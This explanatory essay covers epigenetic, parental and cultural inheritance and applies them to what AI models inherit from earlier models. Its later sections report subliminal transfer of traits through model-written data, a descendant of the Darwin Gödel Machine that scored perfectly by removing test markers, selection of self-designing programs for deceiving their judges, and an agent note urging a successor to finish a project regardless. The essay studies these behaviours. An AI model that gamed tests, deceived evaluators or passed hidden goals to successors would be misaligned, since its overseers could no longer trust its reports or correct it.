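Selection can make up for some losses. If carriers of a rare variant have 1 + s times as many offspring as others, the variant spreads when v(1 + s) is greater than 1. At v = 0.95, an advantage of a little over 5 percent is enough, but at v = 0.5, carriers would need more than twice as many offspring as others.

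*Epigenetic Inheritance, Epimutation, and the Response to Selection* describes an experiment in which researchers selected mice for a coat colour associated with a chemical mark. The colour became more common over the generations only while the mice ate a diet that kept producing new variation (d in the formula).

### Chemical marks on DNA

The best-studied mark is a methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, attached to the DNA letter C. Methylation can silence a gene without changing its sequence. It often occurs where a C is followed by a G, because the opposite strand then also has a C next to a G, and both strands can carry the mark. When a cell copies its DNA, each copy has the mark only on the old strand. Enzymes recognise these half-marked sites and add the missing methyl group, so the pattern survives cell division.

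It is harder to test whether methylation also survives sexual reproduction, because plants or animals that differ in methylation usually differ in DNA too. Researchers avoided this problem in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed, by crossing a normal plant with a nearly identical one that had lost much of its methylation through a mutation, then breeding the mutation out. This produced lines with almost the same DNA but different patterns of methylation. According to *Assessing the Impact of Transgenerational Epigenetic Variation on Complex Traits*, many of the differences lasted for at least eight generations.

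Cortijo, Wardenaar and colleagues, in *Mapping the Epigenetic Basis of Complex Traits*, searched 123 of these lines for regions whose methylation predicted a plant's traits. Three regions accounted for 87 percent of the heritable variation in flowering time, and three for 59 percent of the heritable variation in root length. They accounted for 51 and 33 percent of the total variation, which includes the effects of growing conditions. The team also found a few stretches of DNA that had jumped to new places in the genome, but these had much weaker effects. When they repeated the cross and got plants without those insertions, the plants with short and long roots still had the expected methylation.

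*Partial Reproducibility and Pleiotropic Epigenetic QTLs in Arabidopsis Recombinant Inbred Lines* (Faburrieta, López Ruiz and colleagues, August 2026) reports a close repeat of the flowering experiment, using seeds from the same generation of the lines. The researchers recovered two of the three regions, missed the third and found a new one. They estimate that their experiment had only a 56 percent chance of detecting the region they missed, so the miss is weak evidence against the original finding.

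So methylation can behave much like a gene variant. It is less clear how often this happens in the wild, because a laboratory mutation created the differences between these lines. Cortijo and colleagues found that about 30 percent of these differences overlapped with differences among wild plants. The effects vary by trait. For some of the plant's defensive chemicals, *Comparison of the Relative Potential for Epigenetic and Genetic Variation* attributes 10 to 13 percent of the variation among these lines to methylation. Genes account for roughly 30 to 80 percent in populations that differ genetically.

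Van der Graaf, Wardenaar and colleagues (2015), in *Rate, spectrum, and evolutionary dynamics of spontaneous epimutations*, measured how often the marks change by themselves. In each generation, an unmarked site had a 0.0256 percent chance of gaining a mark, and a marked site had a 0.063 percent chance of losing it. These changes, called epimutations, are about 100,000 times as frequent as mutations in DNA. Still, a marked site has about a 50 percent chance of keeping its mark for 1,100 generations. In the earlier formula, v would be 0.9994.

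### Do the marks matter for adaptation?

*The sources of adaptive variation* (Charlesworth, Barton and Charlesworth, 2017), which called selection on gene variants the only credible source of adaptation, accepts that such marks can last long enough for selection to spread them. Suppose a mark gives its carriers a 1 percent advantage, and 1 in 10,000 copies loses it each generation. Selection and loss then balance when about 1 percent of copies (0.0001/0.01) are unmarked and 99 percent carry the mark.

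Charlesworth and colleagues doubt that many marks are useful. If most methylated sites affected survival, frequent copying errors would keep harming plants, and selection should have made the copying more accurate. That argument requires plants to differ genetically in how accurately they copy the marks. In *Mapping genetic modifiers of epimutation rates identifies VIM2/4 as dosage-sensitive negative regulators*, Zhang, Wanney and colleagues (2026) tracked about 400 *Arabidopsis* lineages for ten generations and found that epimutation rates depended on the plants' genes. They traced a large effect to a deletion between two genes involved in copying methylation. Selection could therefore have made copying more accurate, so the persistence of a high error rate strengthens the case that most marks don't affect survival.

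Charlesworth and colleagues also looked at a catalogue of 252 trait differences within wild species or between close relatives, each of which geneticists had traced to a small region of the genome. They count 184 with an associated change in DNA sequence and one that might be epigenetic. That ratio heavily favours sequence changes, but the other 67 cases had no identified cause, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that sequence changes may be easier to detect.

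Another of their arguments concerns highly inbred lines, whose members have almost identical DNA but still vary in their traits. Selecting among them achieves little, which suggests that the remaining variation isn't heritable. In the interview *Epigenetic inheritance in evolution* (Jablonka and Falkenberg, 2017), Eva Jablonka replies that inbreeding also removes epigenetic differences, and that nobody had tested whether the heritable variation that later appears is partly epigenetic. This is a fair point about newly inbred lines, but methylation changes so much faster than DNA that they should soon regain epigenetic variation, and selection should then work if that variation mattered much.

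Jablonka's other replies are stronger. She says it doesn't matter that the copying machinery probably evolved for something else, such as silencing parasitic DNA. She points out that selection can act on epigenetic variants, so evidence of selection isn't evidence against them. And inheritance over even four generations changes how a population evolves. For example, an inherited response might keep plants alive in a new climate until a mutation produces the same trait more reliably. The marks would then affect evolution without storing the adaptation for long.

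The more radical possibility is that organisms acquire useful marks in response to their surroundings and pass them on. Charlesworth and colleagues accept one likely example, in the worm *C. elegans*. Small RNA molecules that protect a worm from a virus can pass to its descendants for several generations. In another experiment, worms passed on a response to heat for 14 generations, but only if they carried an artificial string of many copies of the relevant gene instead of the normal single copy.

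### Can mammals inherit the marks?

Mammals erase most methylation in the cells that become eggs and sperm, so a methylation mark can be inherited only if it escapes erasure or comes back afterwards. In 2023 Takahashi and colleagues seemed to have found such a case in mice. As *Keep Fingers on the CpG Islands* explains, they worked on two genes, one that affects cholesterol and one that affects obesity. In mouse cells, they inserted foreign DNA with no C–G pairs into a normally unmethylated region of each gene, and the region became methylated. They then cut the foreign DNA out and used the cells to produce mice, which kept the methylation and passed it on for at least four generations.

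Critics dispute what the mice inherited. Cutting out the insert left a few altered DNA letters behind. Sapozhnikov and Szyf (2024), in *Genetic confounds of transgenerational epigenetic inheritance in mice*, argue that the method is likely to cause further genetic changes and present evidence that it did. If a change in DNA causes each generation to methylate the region again, this is ordinary genetic inheritance. *Loss of CpG island immunity to DNA methylation induced by mutation*, a more sympathetic comment, calls the persistence remarkable but points out that germ cells erase this methylation and later restore it. Something other than the methylation must therefore carry the information needed to restore it. Even on the most favourable reading, genetic engineering started the process, so the experiment doesn't show a mouse passing on something it acquired from experience.

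Korolenko, Nilsson and colleagues followed rats for 20 generations after their ancestors' exposure to the fungicide vinclozolin, and reported the results in February 2026 in *Stability of Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Transgenerational Inheritance of Adult-Onset Disease*. According to Washington State University's *Toxic exposure creates disease risk over 20 generations*, a single exposure during pregnancy raised the risk of disease in all 20 generations, and the problems became worse in later ones.

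This is odd if the cause is a mark that fades. At v = 0.95, only 36 percent of the original effect would remain after 20 generations, and the effect could never grow. Either the altered state reinforces itself, or something else is building up in these rats, such as genetic differences from the unexposed line. Because the rats inherited disease, the result is also little evidence that this channel helps animals adapt.

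Genetic differences are a common confounder in this field. Mueller, Merondun and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenetic variation in light of population genetic practice*, reviewed 52 studies of methylation and found that only 23 percent controlled even partly for genetic variation. The average group had 18 samples, far too few to detect small effects. Bird (2024), in *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance*, considers mammals in particular and calls the evidence for many forms of environmentally induced inheritance inconclusive, which still seems right.

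### Parental effects

A mother can affect her young through egg yolk, nutrients in the womb, milk or care, without any mark on their DNA. These maternal effects are the least controversial form of inheritance besides genes, and Charlesworth and colleagues note that ordinary models of evolution have long included them.

Most parental effects fade quickly. If a hungry year makes birds lay small eggs, the chicks start small, but with enough food they may grow up to lay normal eggs. Even an effect on grandchildren doesn't have to involve lasting inheritance. A chemical swallowed by a pregnant rat can reach the fetus, and a female fetus already contains the cells that will become her eggs. The first descendants with no direct exposure are therefore the pregnant rat's great-grandchildren.

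Fathers can have effects too. *Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance of Traumatic Experience in Mammals* describes an experiment in which researchers gave male mice electric shocks while they smelled the chemical acetophenone. Their offspring and grand-offspring were unusually sensitive to the smell, though nobody had shocked them. In April 2026, *Fear conditioning biases olfactory sensory neuron frequencies across generations* reported that such training gave the mice 33 percent more of the nose cells that respond to acetophenone. Training with a different smell produced a 39 percent increase in the cells that respond to it. The study also reports an increase in the trained males' offspring, which grew up apart from their fathers. This could be useful to a mouse, but an effect on one generation of offspring can't build up unless something keeps renewing it.

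Behaviour sometimes provides that renewal. In 1999 Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and colleagues reported that female rats whose mothers licked them a lot tended to lick their own pups a lot. Females raised by foster mothers took after the foster mother, so genes alone couldn't explain the pattern. Because each generation rebuilds the trait in the next, it could in principle last a long time. But the transmission would stop if a less attentive rat raised a daughter, since the daughter has only one mother to learn from.

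### Social learning and culture

As Ramsey and De Block point out in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, people can learn from almost anyone, including teachers, friends, their own children and dead authors. This makes cultural generations hard to define, so Ramsey and De Block suggest measuring the spread of a custom over time instead.

In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out an influential theory of gene–culture coevolution, in which genes affect how people learn, and what people learn affects which genes spread. Dairying is an example of culture changing selection on genes. In the other direction, selection should favour children who are inclined to copy people who have survived, because finding out for oneself which mushrooms are poisonous is dangerous. But copying at random would preserve bad habits as easily as good ones. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson,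 2026) describes how, according to the theory, people evolved biases about whom and what to copy.

People tend to copy those with prestige. A boy who wants to hunt well may not know whether the best hunter owes his success to his arrows, his diet or his prayers. Copying all three is reasonable, but it also spreads habits that have nothing to do with hunting.

Another is conformity, a tendency to adopt whatever most people do. In a simple version, each child looks at three adults chosen at random and follows the majority. If a share p of the adults follow a custom, the share of children who adopt it is

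p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

the chance that all three adults follow it plus the chance that exactly two do. A custom that starts at 60 percent rises to 65 percent in the next generation and 97 percent after five. One that starts at 40 percent falls to 3 percent.

Conformity makes culture more durable than any one person's memory. A child who misunderstands one neighbour can still learn the custom from the others. Conformity also helps neighbouring groups stay different, because immigrants' children tend to adopt the local majority's customs. That would help explain why values vary more between neighbouring countries than genes do.

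Some researchers doubt that these biases evolved genetically. Jansson cites evidence that children may acquire them through social interaction and simple association, in which case culture also affects how people learn. According to another theory, cultural attraction, people rebuild ideas rather than copy them. Two people may tell the same folk tale because both have changed it in ways that make it more memorable. So a custom that influences behaviour for centuries has not necessarily been copied accurately.

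When copying is accurate, improvements can accumulate. This process, called cumulative culture, lets people use far more knowledge than anyone could discover in a lifetime. Nobody could have invented the cart without the wheel, or the scroll without ink and a writing system. Suppose each generation of toolmakers adds one improvement. If each generation passes on only half of what it knows, the next will inherit just one improvement in the long run, but if it passes on 95 percent, the next will inherit 19. Writing and schools reduce the losses further.

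### How a custom can spread while costing children

A gene variant that makes its carriers have fewer surviving children usually disappears, unless it helps relatives enough to compensate. A custom doesn't have this problem, because it can spread to other people's children. Let b be the average number of children per follower, counting each child as half for each parent, so that b = 1 keeps a population at the same size. Suppose a share h of those children take up the custom, and each follower also converts r people from other families. In a population of steady size, the custom spreads as long as

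bh + r > 1.

If followers of a custom have half the usual number of children (b = 0.5), keep 80 percent of them as followers (h = 0.8) and convert 0.8 outsiders each (r = 0.8), they leave 1.2 followers each, so their number grows by 20 percent a generation. A gene variant that halved its carriers' reproduction, with no benefit to relatives, would shrink to about a thousandth of its original frequency in ten generations.

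Celibacy is the extreme case, where b = 0 and each monk has to attract just over one novice in his lifetime for the order to grow. Buddhist monasticism has lasted for about 2,500 years, or roughly 100 generations, even though its monks are supposed to have no children. But it depends on other people having children, and r falls as the supply of outsiders runs out, so a whole society couldn't live this way for long.

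Natural selection limits how much culture can reduce biological fitness, but it does not remove every harmful custom. People who copied mostly harmful customs would have left few descendants, and cultural knowledge helped humans settle most of the planet. Ramsey and De Block mention a fictional dialogue by the economist Reinhard Selten in which one speaker goes further and claims that cultural evolution tends to maximise biological fitness. But genes for copying need only increase fitness on average to spread. A tendency to learn from admired people can spread because it helps most children learn to find food, even if it leads some of them to join a monastery and have no children.

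### Which channels shape what people want?

Chemical marks probably contribute little to differences in human goals. They persist across generations in plants, but the evidence in mammals is disputed, and no study discussed here shows that people inherit a particular motive through them. Parental care plausibly affects how anxious or trusting a child becomes. It may also affect how that child later treats their own children, though any generation can treat its children differently.

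Culture is the strongest non-genetic channel of inheritance. It can preserve a goal for a hundred generations and spread it among people who share few recent ancestors. It also provides much of the detail in what people want. Genes may incline someone to seek respect, but whether they seek it by raising ten children, winning a duel or taking a vow of chastity depends largely on whom the people around them admire.

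A person's lack of interest in having descendants therefore has at least two possible explanations. A genetic motive that once led to reproduction may no longer do so in new conditions, as the evolution analogy supposes. Or the person may have learned a goal that spread because people copied it, and that goal may never have served reproduction. Monks, for example, were already choosing not to have children more than two thousand years before modern contraception.

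## What do AI models inherit from earlier models?

Human culture passes on skills as well as goals, such as those of a monk. One critic of the evolution analogy thinks this cultural transmission explains humanity's sudden rise better than any change in the brain. AI models also inherit weights, training text and written instructions from one another. A model may inherit skills in these ways without inheriting goals, so claims about each need separate evidence.

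### When learning outlives the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts from the fact that nearly everything most animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and only a slight change in gene frequencies remains. People, however, pass part of what they learn to the next generation.

Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared stock of knowledge, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

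The estimate assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, even though most updates go toward relearning what earlier people already knew, such as how to walk. But the margin is so wide that culture would still be well ahead with a much lower figure.

Other animals also pass things on without genes, but they lose so much at each step that what they accumulate soon stops growing, whereas human culture loses little enough to keep accumulating. This difference offers a reply to a stronger objection, that if non-genetic inheritance is so useful, other species should have evolved to gain much more from it.

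Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. To repeat what happened with humans, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective doesn't include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Developers instead put most of their computing power into training one large model directly. They usually start each new model from scratch, which discards earlier work, but each leading model has used far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all its predecessors together used only about 11 percent of what it uses, so reusing their work perfectly would add little.

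Pope accepts that AI could advance rapidly, either by speeding up AI research or by gathering and refining its own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study beforehand.

### Systems that go on learning

Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* emphasises a different ability, autonomous learning. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no outside teacher. A reply posted below *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, also kept improving the longer it trained. The reply held that language models basically lacked this ability, because nobody knew how to keep improving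 their weights in the same way.

In September 2026, OpenAI ran something much like the locked building. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, about 10,000 agents shared their intermediate findings, built on the promising ones, and in about 88 hours reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They spent another 17 hours converting the solution into a form a computer could check and verifying it.

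Agents can build up knowledge like this without any change to their weights by writing results into files that they or other agents read later. Agents with lasting memory therefore fit part of Byrnes's description, because their knowledge grows and survives. But a note helps only when an agent finds it and has room to read it, whereas a mathematician is changed by practice. Developers can partly overcome this limitation by training a model on its own records, as Dodgson and colleagues did with the model that learned to free up storage space.

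A model that reasons for hours before it receives a single reward looks a little like a brain that learns for decades before selection acts on it. But the model starts with what it learned from human text, and a trainer can reward or penalise the reasoning itself, while natural selection can't act directly on an animal's experiences.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests that the degree of supervision matters more than the cycle of generations. It borrows Byrnes's story of a designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. Supervision seems a better test of where Pope's argument applies. Pope is right that developers don't delete a billion learners to keep one small change, but a long-running agent could learn a great deal between human checks.

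Pope makes a separate argument about goals rather than ability. He treats ancient and modern people as different training runs, because each brain learned afresh in its own surroundings. The difference between their behaviour therefore doesn't show how one trained system acts in new conditions. However, brains inherit much the same reward circuits, so the runs are less separate than this suggests. A new AI model is also wholly or partly a fresh run, and whether it shares an older model's goals depends on what it inherits from that model.

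| Channel | How it works | Rough human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights | Developers continue training a copy of an existing model | Genes |
| Distillation | A "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model | Apprenticeship |
| Model-written data | Text from one model enters another's training data | Books by earlier generations |
| Public text about AI | Models learn from what people write about AI | Stories about one's own people |
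| Principles and memory files | A later model reads, or trains on, a written document | Laws and diaries |

### A preference hidden in numbers

The first two channels can interact. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues followed much the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student to name its favourite animal. When the teacher had been told to love cats, its students sometimes chose cats.

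A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The model's preference for cats is b, and its tendency to write a certain number is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises b to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. The student is trained to match only the number tendency. Gradient descent changes the two weights equally and stops when each is 0.5, so the student's preference for cats rises to 0.5 even though its training data never mentioned cats. If the student were instead a model whose preference for cats was a − b, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

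It matters whether the teacher and student models share a starting point. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers. When the OLMo teacher favored tigers, the Qwen student named tigers in 2.6 percent of answers, down from 8.4 percent before training. The largest rise in any of the six tests was for dogs, from 11.9 to 13.2 percent.

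But the dependence isn't absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separately varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data in Pythia, a family of small models. They counted how many students ended with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, whose teachers had no special preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
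|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually only faintly. Tang and colleagues also tested a common form of distillation in which the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, related models had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In one such pairing, almost none of the effect remained when the team hid the probabilities of animal names from the student, so the student had probably learned the preference fairly directly from those probabilities.

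Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. This rose to 50.4 percent after training, but only when the model's standing instructions matched those used in training. Without any instructions, it was 12.9 percent. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did find one in a much smaller model, so LoRA doesn't seem to be the only cause. The effect's sensitivity to context is a better reason to doubt that the student has acquired a stable goal.

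*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives another reason. Earlier experiments used teachers that liked a particular animal, so they could not show whether students inherited the liking or merely a tendency to mention the animal. A teacher that hated owls would help distinguish the two. If its students named owls as their favourite animal, they would have inherited the tendency to mention owls but not the teacher's dislike of them.

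Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student built on the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but remained far less accurate than its teacher. A control student, trained on answers from the ordinary model, stayed at 26.6 percent. A student built on another company's model scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control's 9.3 percent.

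Hidden transfer is therefore strongest when a developer trains its next model on the output of a closely related one. Even if the developer deletes every mention of an unwanted trait from that output, the new model may still acquire it. Checking the source model for the trait first seems more reliable than filtering its text.

### Stories about AI

Language models are also trained on what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that lie or seize power. If a model learns from this text how an AI assistant behaves, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial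 documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. For example, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

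| Training text | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to new scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to guessing, and the extra bad examples made no difference in the second column. Removing the AI text helped, but the resulting model knew much less about AI.

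Developers train models further before releasing them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a model that can recognise bad behaviour learns more easily to avoid it.

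The good examples also worked when they were added only in the last 1 percent of the initial training. The rate of bad choices after the further training was then 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples were present throughout, so trying the method takes little extra training. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and each model came from a single run. The result is good evidence that public text affects a model's predictions of what an AI assistant will do, but weaker evidence about what the model would pursue over a long task.

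### Learning from one's own output

Dalla Riva points out that models now write some of the text and code that make up the world later models learn about. For a time, many people feared that this would ruin the later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, trained the next on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

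Rare content disappears first, much as rare gene variants disappear by chance in a small population. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn it.

The experiment replaced nearly all the old text each time, which developers have no reason to do. Even in Shumailov's own tests, keeping 10 percent of the original data prevented most of the damage. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, let E be the error of the first generation, which learns from real data. After n generations the error is

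n × E if each generation's data replace the last,

and at most

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if the data accumulate.

After ten generations, that is 10E in the first case and no more than 1.55E in the second. The second never exceeds 1.65E, however long the process runs. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern, so collapse now looks like a consequence of throwing real data away.

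These results concern accuracy. A slant such as flattery could still spread through an accumulating collection, because the human text would remain but make up a shrinking share of it.

Pope's worry about AI systems that refine their own training data is of this second kind. He thinks models get their values much more from data than from design details. The direct effect of a training example is fairly predictable, since training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. He is less confident about what happens after many rounds of models training on other models' output.

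Written principles may help to steady such a process. In Constitutional AI, a model rewrites text to fit a list of principles and then trains on the result. The list can pass unchanged from one version to the next, which no other channel here guarantees. But if each version learns from its predecessor's interpretation of the list, the interpretation can drift even though the wording stays the same. Memory files can also carry a goal. An agent might leave a note telling its successor to finish a project no matter what, and the successor might obey even though its weights encode no preference for the project. People can read and delete such a note far more easily than they can find a preference in billions of weights.

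### Faster adaptation, even to the wrong thing

How much does inheriting improvements speed things up? *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, compares three mechanisms mathematically. As an illustration, suppose birds nest on either high or low ground. Only high nests survive a wet year and only low nests survive a dry one. If a fraction p of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run puts the same fraction p of its nests on high ground. One that puts a fraction f there instead loses growth in each generation equal to

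p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose the climate changes and the share of wet years rises from 40 to 60 percent. One bird in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that places 60 percent of its nests high. The rest still place 40 percent there, and their loss is 0.081 per generation.

In the Darwinian version, behaviour never changes and the better lineage has to outgrow the other. In the Lamarckian version, birds also learn, and each generation inherits behaviour that closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the ideal. In the agent-directed version, birds first try out variants of their behaviour, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and the birds continue learning from there.

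| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which the loss shrinks | Generations to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | Higher still | 3.9 |

The first two rates are close, so learning isn't much faster than selection here once both are under way. Most of the 145 generations pass while a very rare lineage becomes common, which takes roughly log(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations. If learning closed less than about 8 percent of the gap per generation, the Darwinian rate would be higher.

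The result most relevant to AI safety concerns an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose it favours birds that place 70 percent of their nests high. By the evaluator's measure, the birds improve as fast as before, but they go past the right behaviour and settle at 70 percent, where they permanently lose 0.023 per generation. Trying more variants speeds up the measured improvement, but only gets the birds to the wrong target sooner. If the target were 80 percent, they would lose 0.105 per generation, more than the 0.081 they lost before they adapted at all.

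Natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the lineage with the right behaviour still leaves more chicks. But with the target at 70 percent, that lineage would take about 400 generations to grow from one bird in 10,000 to half the population.

The theorem follows fairly directly from its assumptions, which are that there are only two actions, every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, the evaluator always picks the closest variant, and the target doesn't move. The system learns exactly what the evaluator rewards, but the evaluator is wrong. This is the opposite of the failure in the evolution analogy, where a system learns a goal that differs from its training objective. In a real case of a system satisfying a faulty evaluator, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own code, earned a perfect score by removing the markers that testers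 used to detect when it had only pretended to use a tool.

### AI systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that improvements always go in a known direction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, each program designs its own successors, which may have little in common with it, and no program appears twice. People can't control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors receive. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

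When programs design their successors, fitness doesn't necessarily rise. Each program could design a slightly worse one, and the whole line would decline. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants design their own successors, so a program that performs very well but designs poorly will lose out.

Harris proves that a form of exact inheritance changes this. Suppose every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which performs equally well and only copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of design can reach. For example, a program of fitness 8 might produce 10 percent locked copies and 90 percent new designs of fitness 5, whose successors are no better. The locked copies multiply by 8 each generation and the others by 5, so after five more generations the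 locked copies are in the majority, even though most of the program's first offspring were worse designs.

High fitness is useful to people only if it correlates with what they want. Even high average fitness does not protect people if one rare program can do unlimited harm. If programs gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge them, Harris finds that evolution will select for both traits. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement.

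That advice may help against flattery, but the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated on an automatic test, with no person to flatter. The theory also leaves out communication between AI systems and any changes they make to how they design successors in response to what other systems or people do. Describing a program that behaved well only while people were deciding its share of computing power would therefore require a different model.

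## Does falling human fertility show evolved goals failing?

The evolution analogy rests mainly on the fact that people now have fewer children than at any earlier time, often on purpose. Fertility began to fall long before modern contraception, which proponents of the analogy usually cite. The rival explanations of the decline imply different things about human goals.

### The decline and its timing

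The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if birth rates at every age stayed as they are now. According to Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the world rate has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2, and two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to sustain the population without immigration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

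Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, conclude that humanity is probably below replacement fertility for the first time. They put global replacement at about 2.20 children per woman, which is higher than in rich countries because more children die young in poor ones. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

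National fertility rates vary widely. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* gives 6.0 for Chad and 1.2 for Mauritius. South Korea's rate reached a low of 0.72 in 2023, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026), and had risen to 0.80 by 2025. At 0.80 and without migration, each generation would be about 38 percent the size of the one before, and the third would be about 5 percent of the original size.

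In Yudkowsky's account, human behaviour tracked fitness until a burst of technology, including contraception, broke the connection. The dates don't fit this very well. French fertility started to fall in the late eighteenth century, and most of Europe followed in the late nineteenth and early twentieth, long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Couples relied heavily on withdrawal, which needs no technology. One large group of Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 averaged only 1.7 children, and most of the women had finished having children before the pill reached Sweden in 1964.

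Some societies limited family size much earlier, by harsher means. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Neglect alone can also kill a newborn, so people have always had some control over how many children they raise.

### Misfiring drives

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews the evolutionary explanations. The simplest is adaptive lag, the idea that people still have motives that suited earlier conditions. On this account, selection gave people a desire for sex and status, not for a particular number of children, and two centuries is too short for evolution to catch up. Many evolutionary psychologists favour this explanation, but Colleran finds almost no theoretical work that develops it for fertility.

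Contraception alone can't explain the decline in fertility. Colleran points out that in sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraceptives often have more children than women who don't. People can use contraceptives to delay a first child or space births, as well as to stop having children. They seem to use them mainly to have the number of children they already want, so we still need to explain why they came to want small families.

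### Fewer children with better prospects

Having as many babies as possible was probably never the best way to leave descendants. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, explains that a "Darwinian demon", an imaginary creature that reproduces at the maximum rate, would not succeed in the real world. For example, a mother with ten babies might see three grow up, while one with six might have enough food to raise four. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of such a trade-off in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, before modern healthcare.

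Parents in rich countries may have fewer children in order to give each a better start. In the optimistic version of this explanation, the children's wealth and education eventually bring the family more descendants. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status because these used to help their children survive and reproduce. In his account, parents still have fewer children for the sake of status, even though nearly all children now survive anyway.

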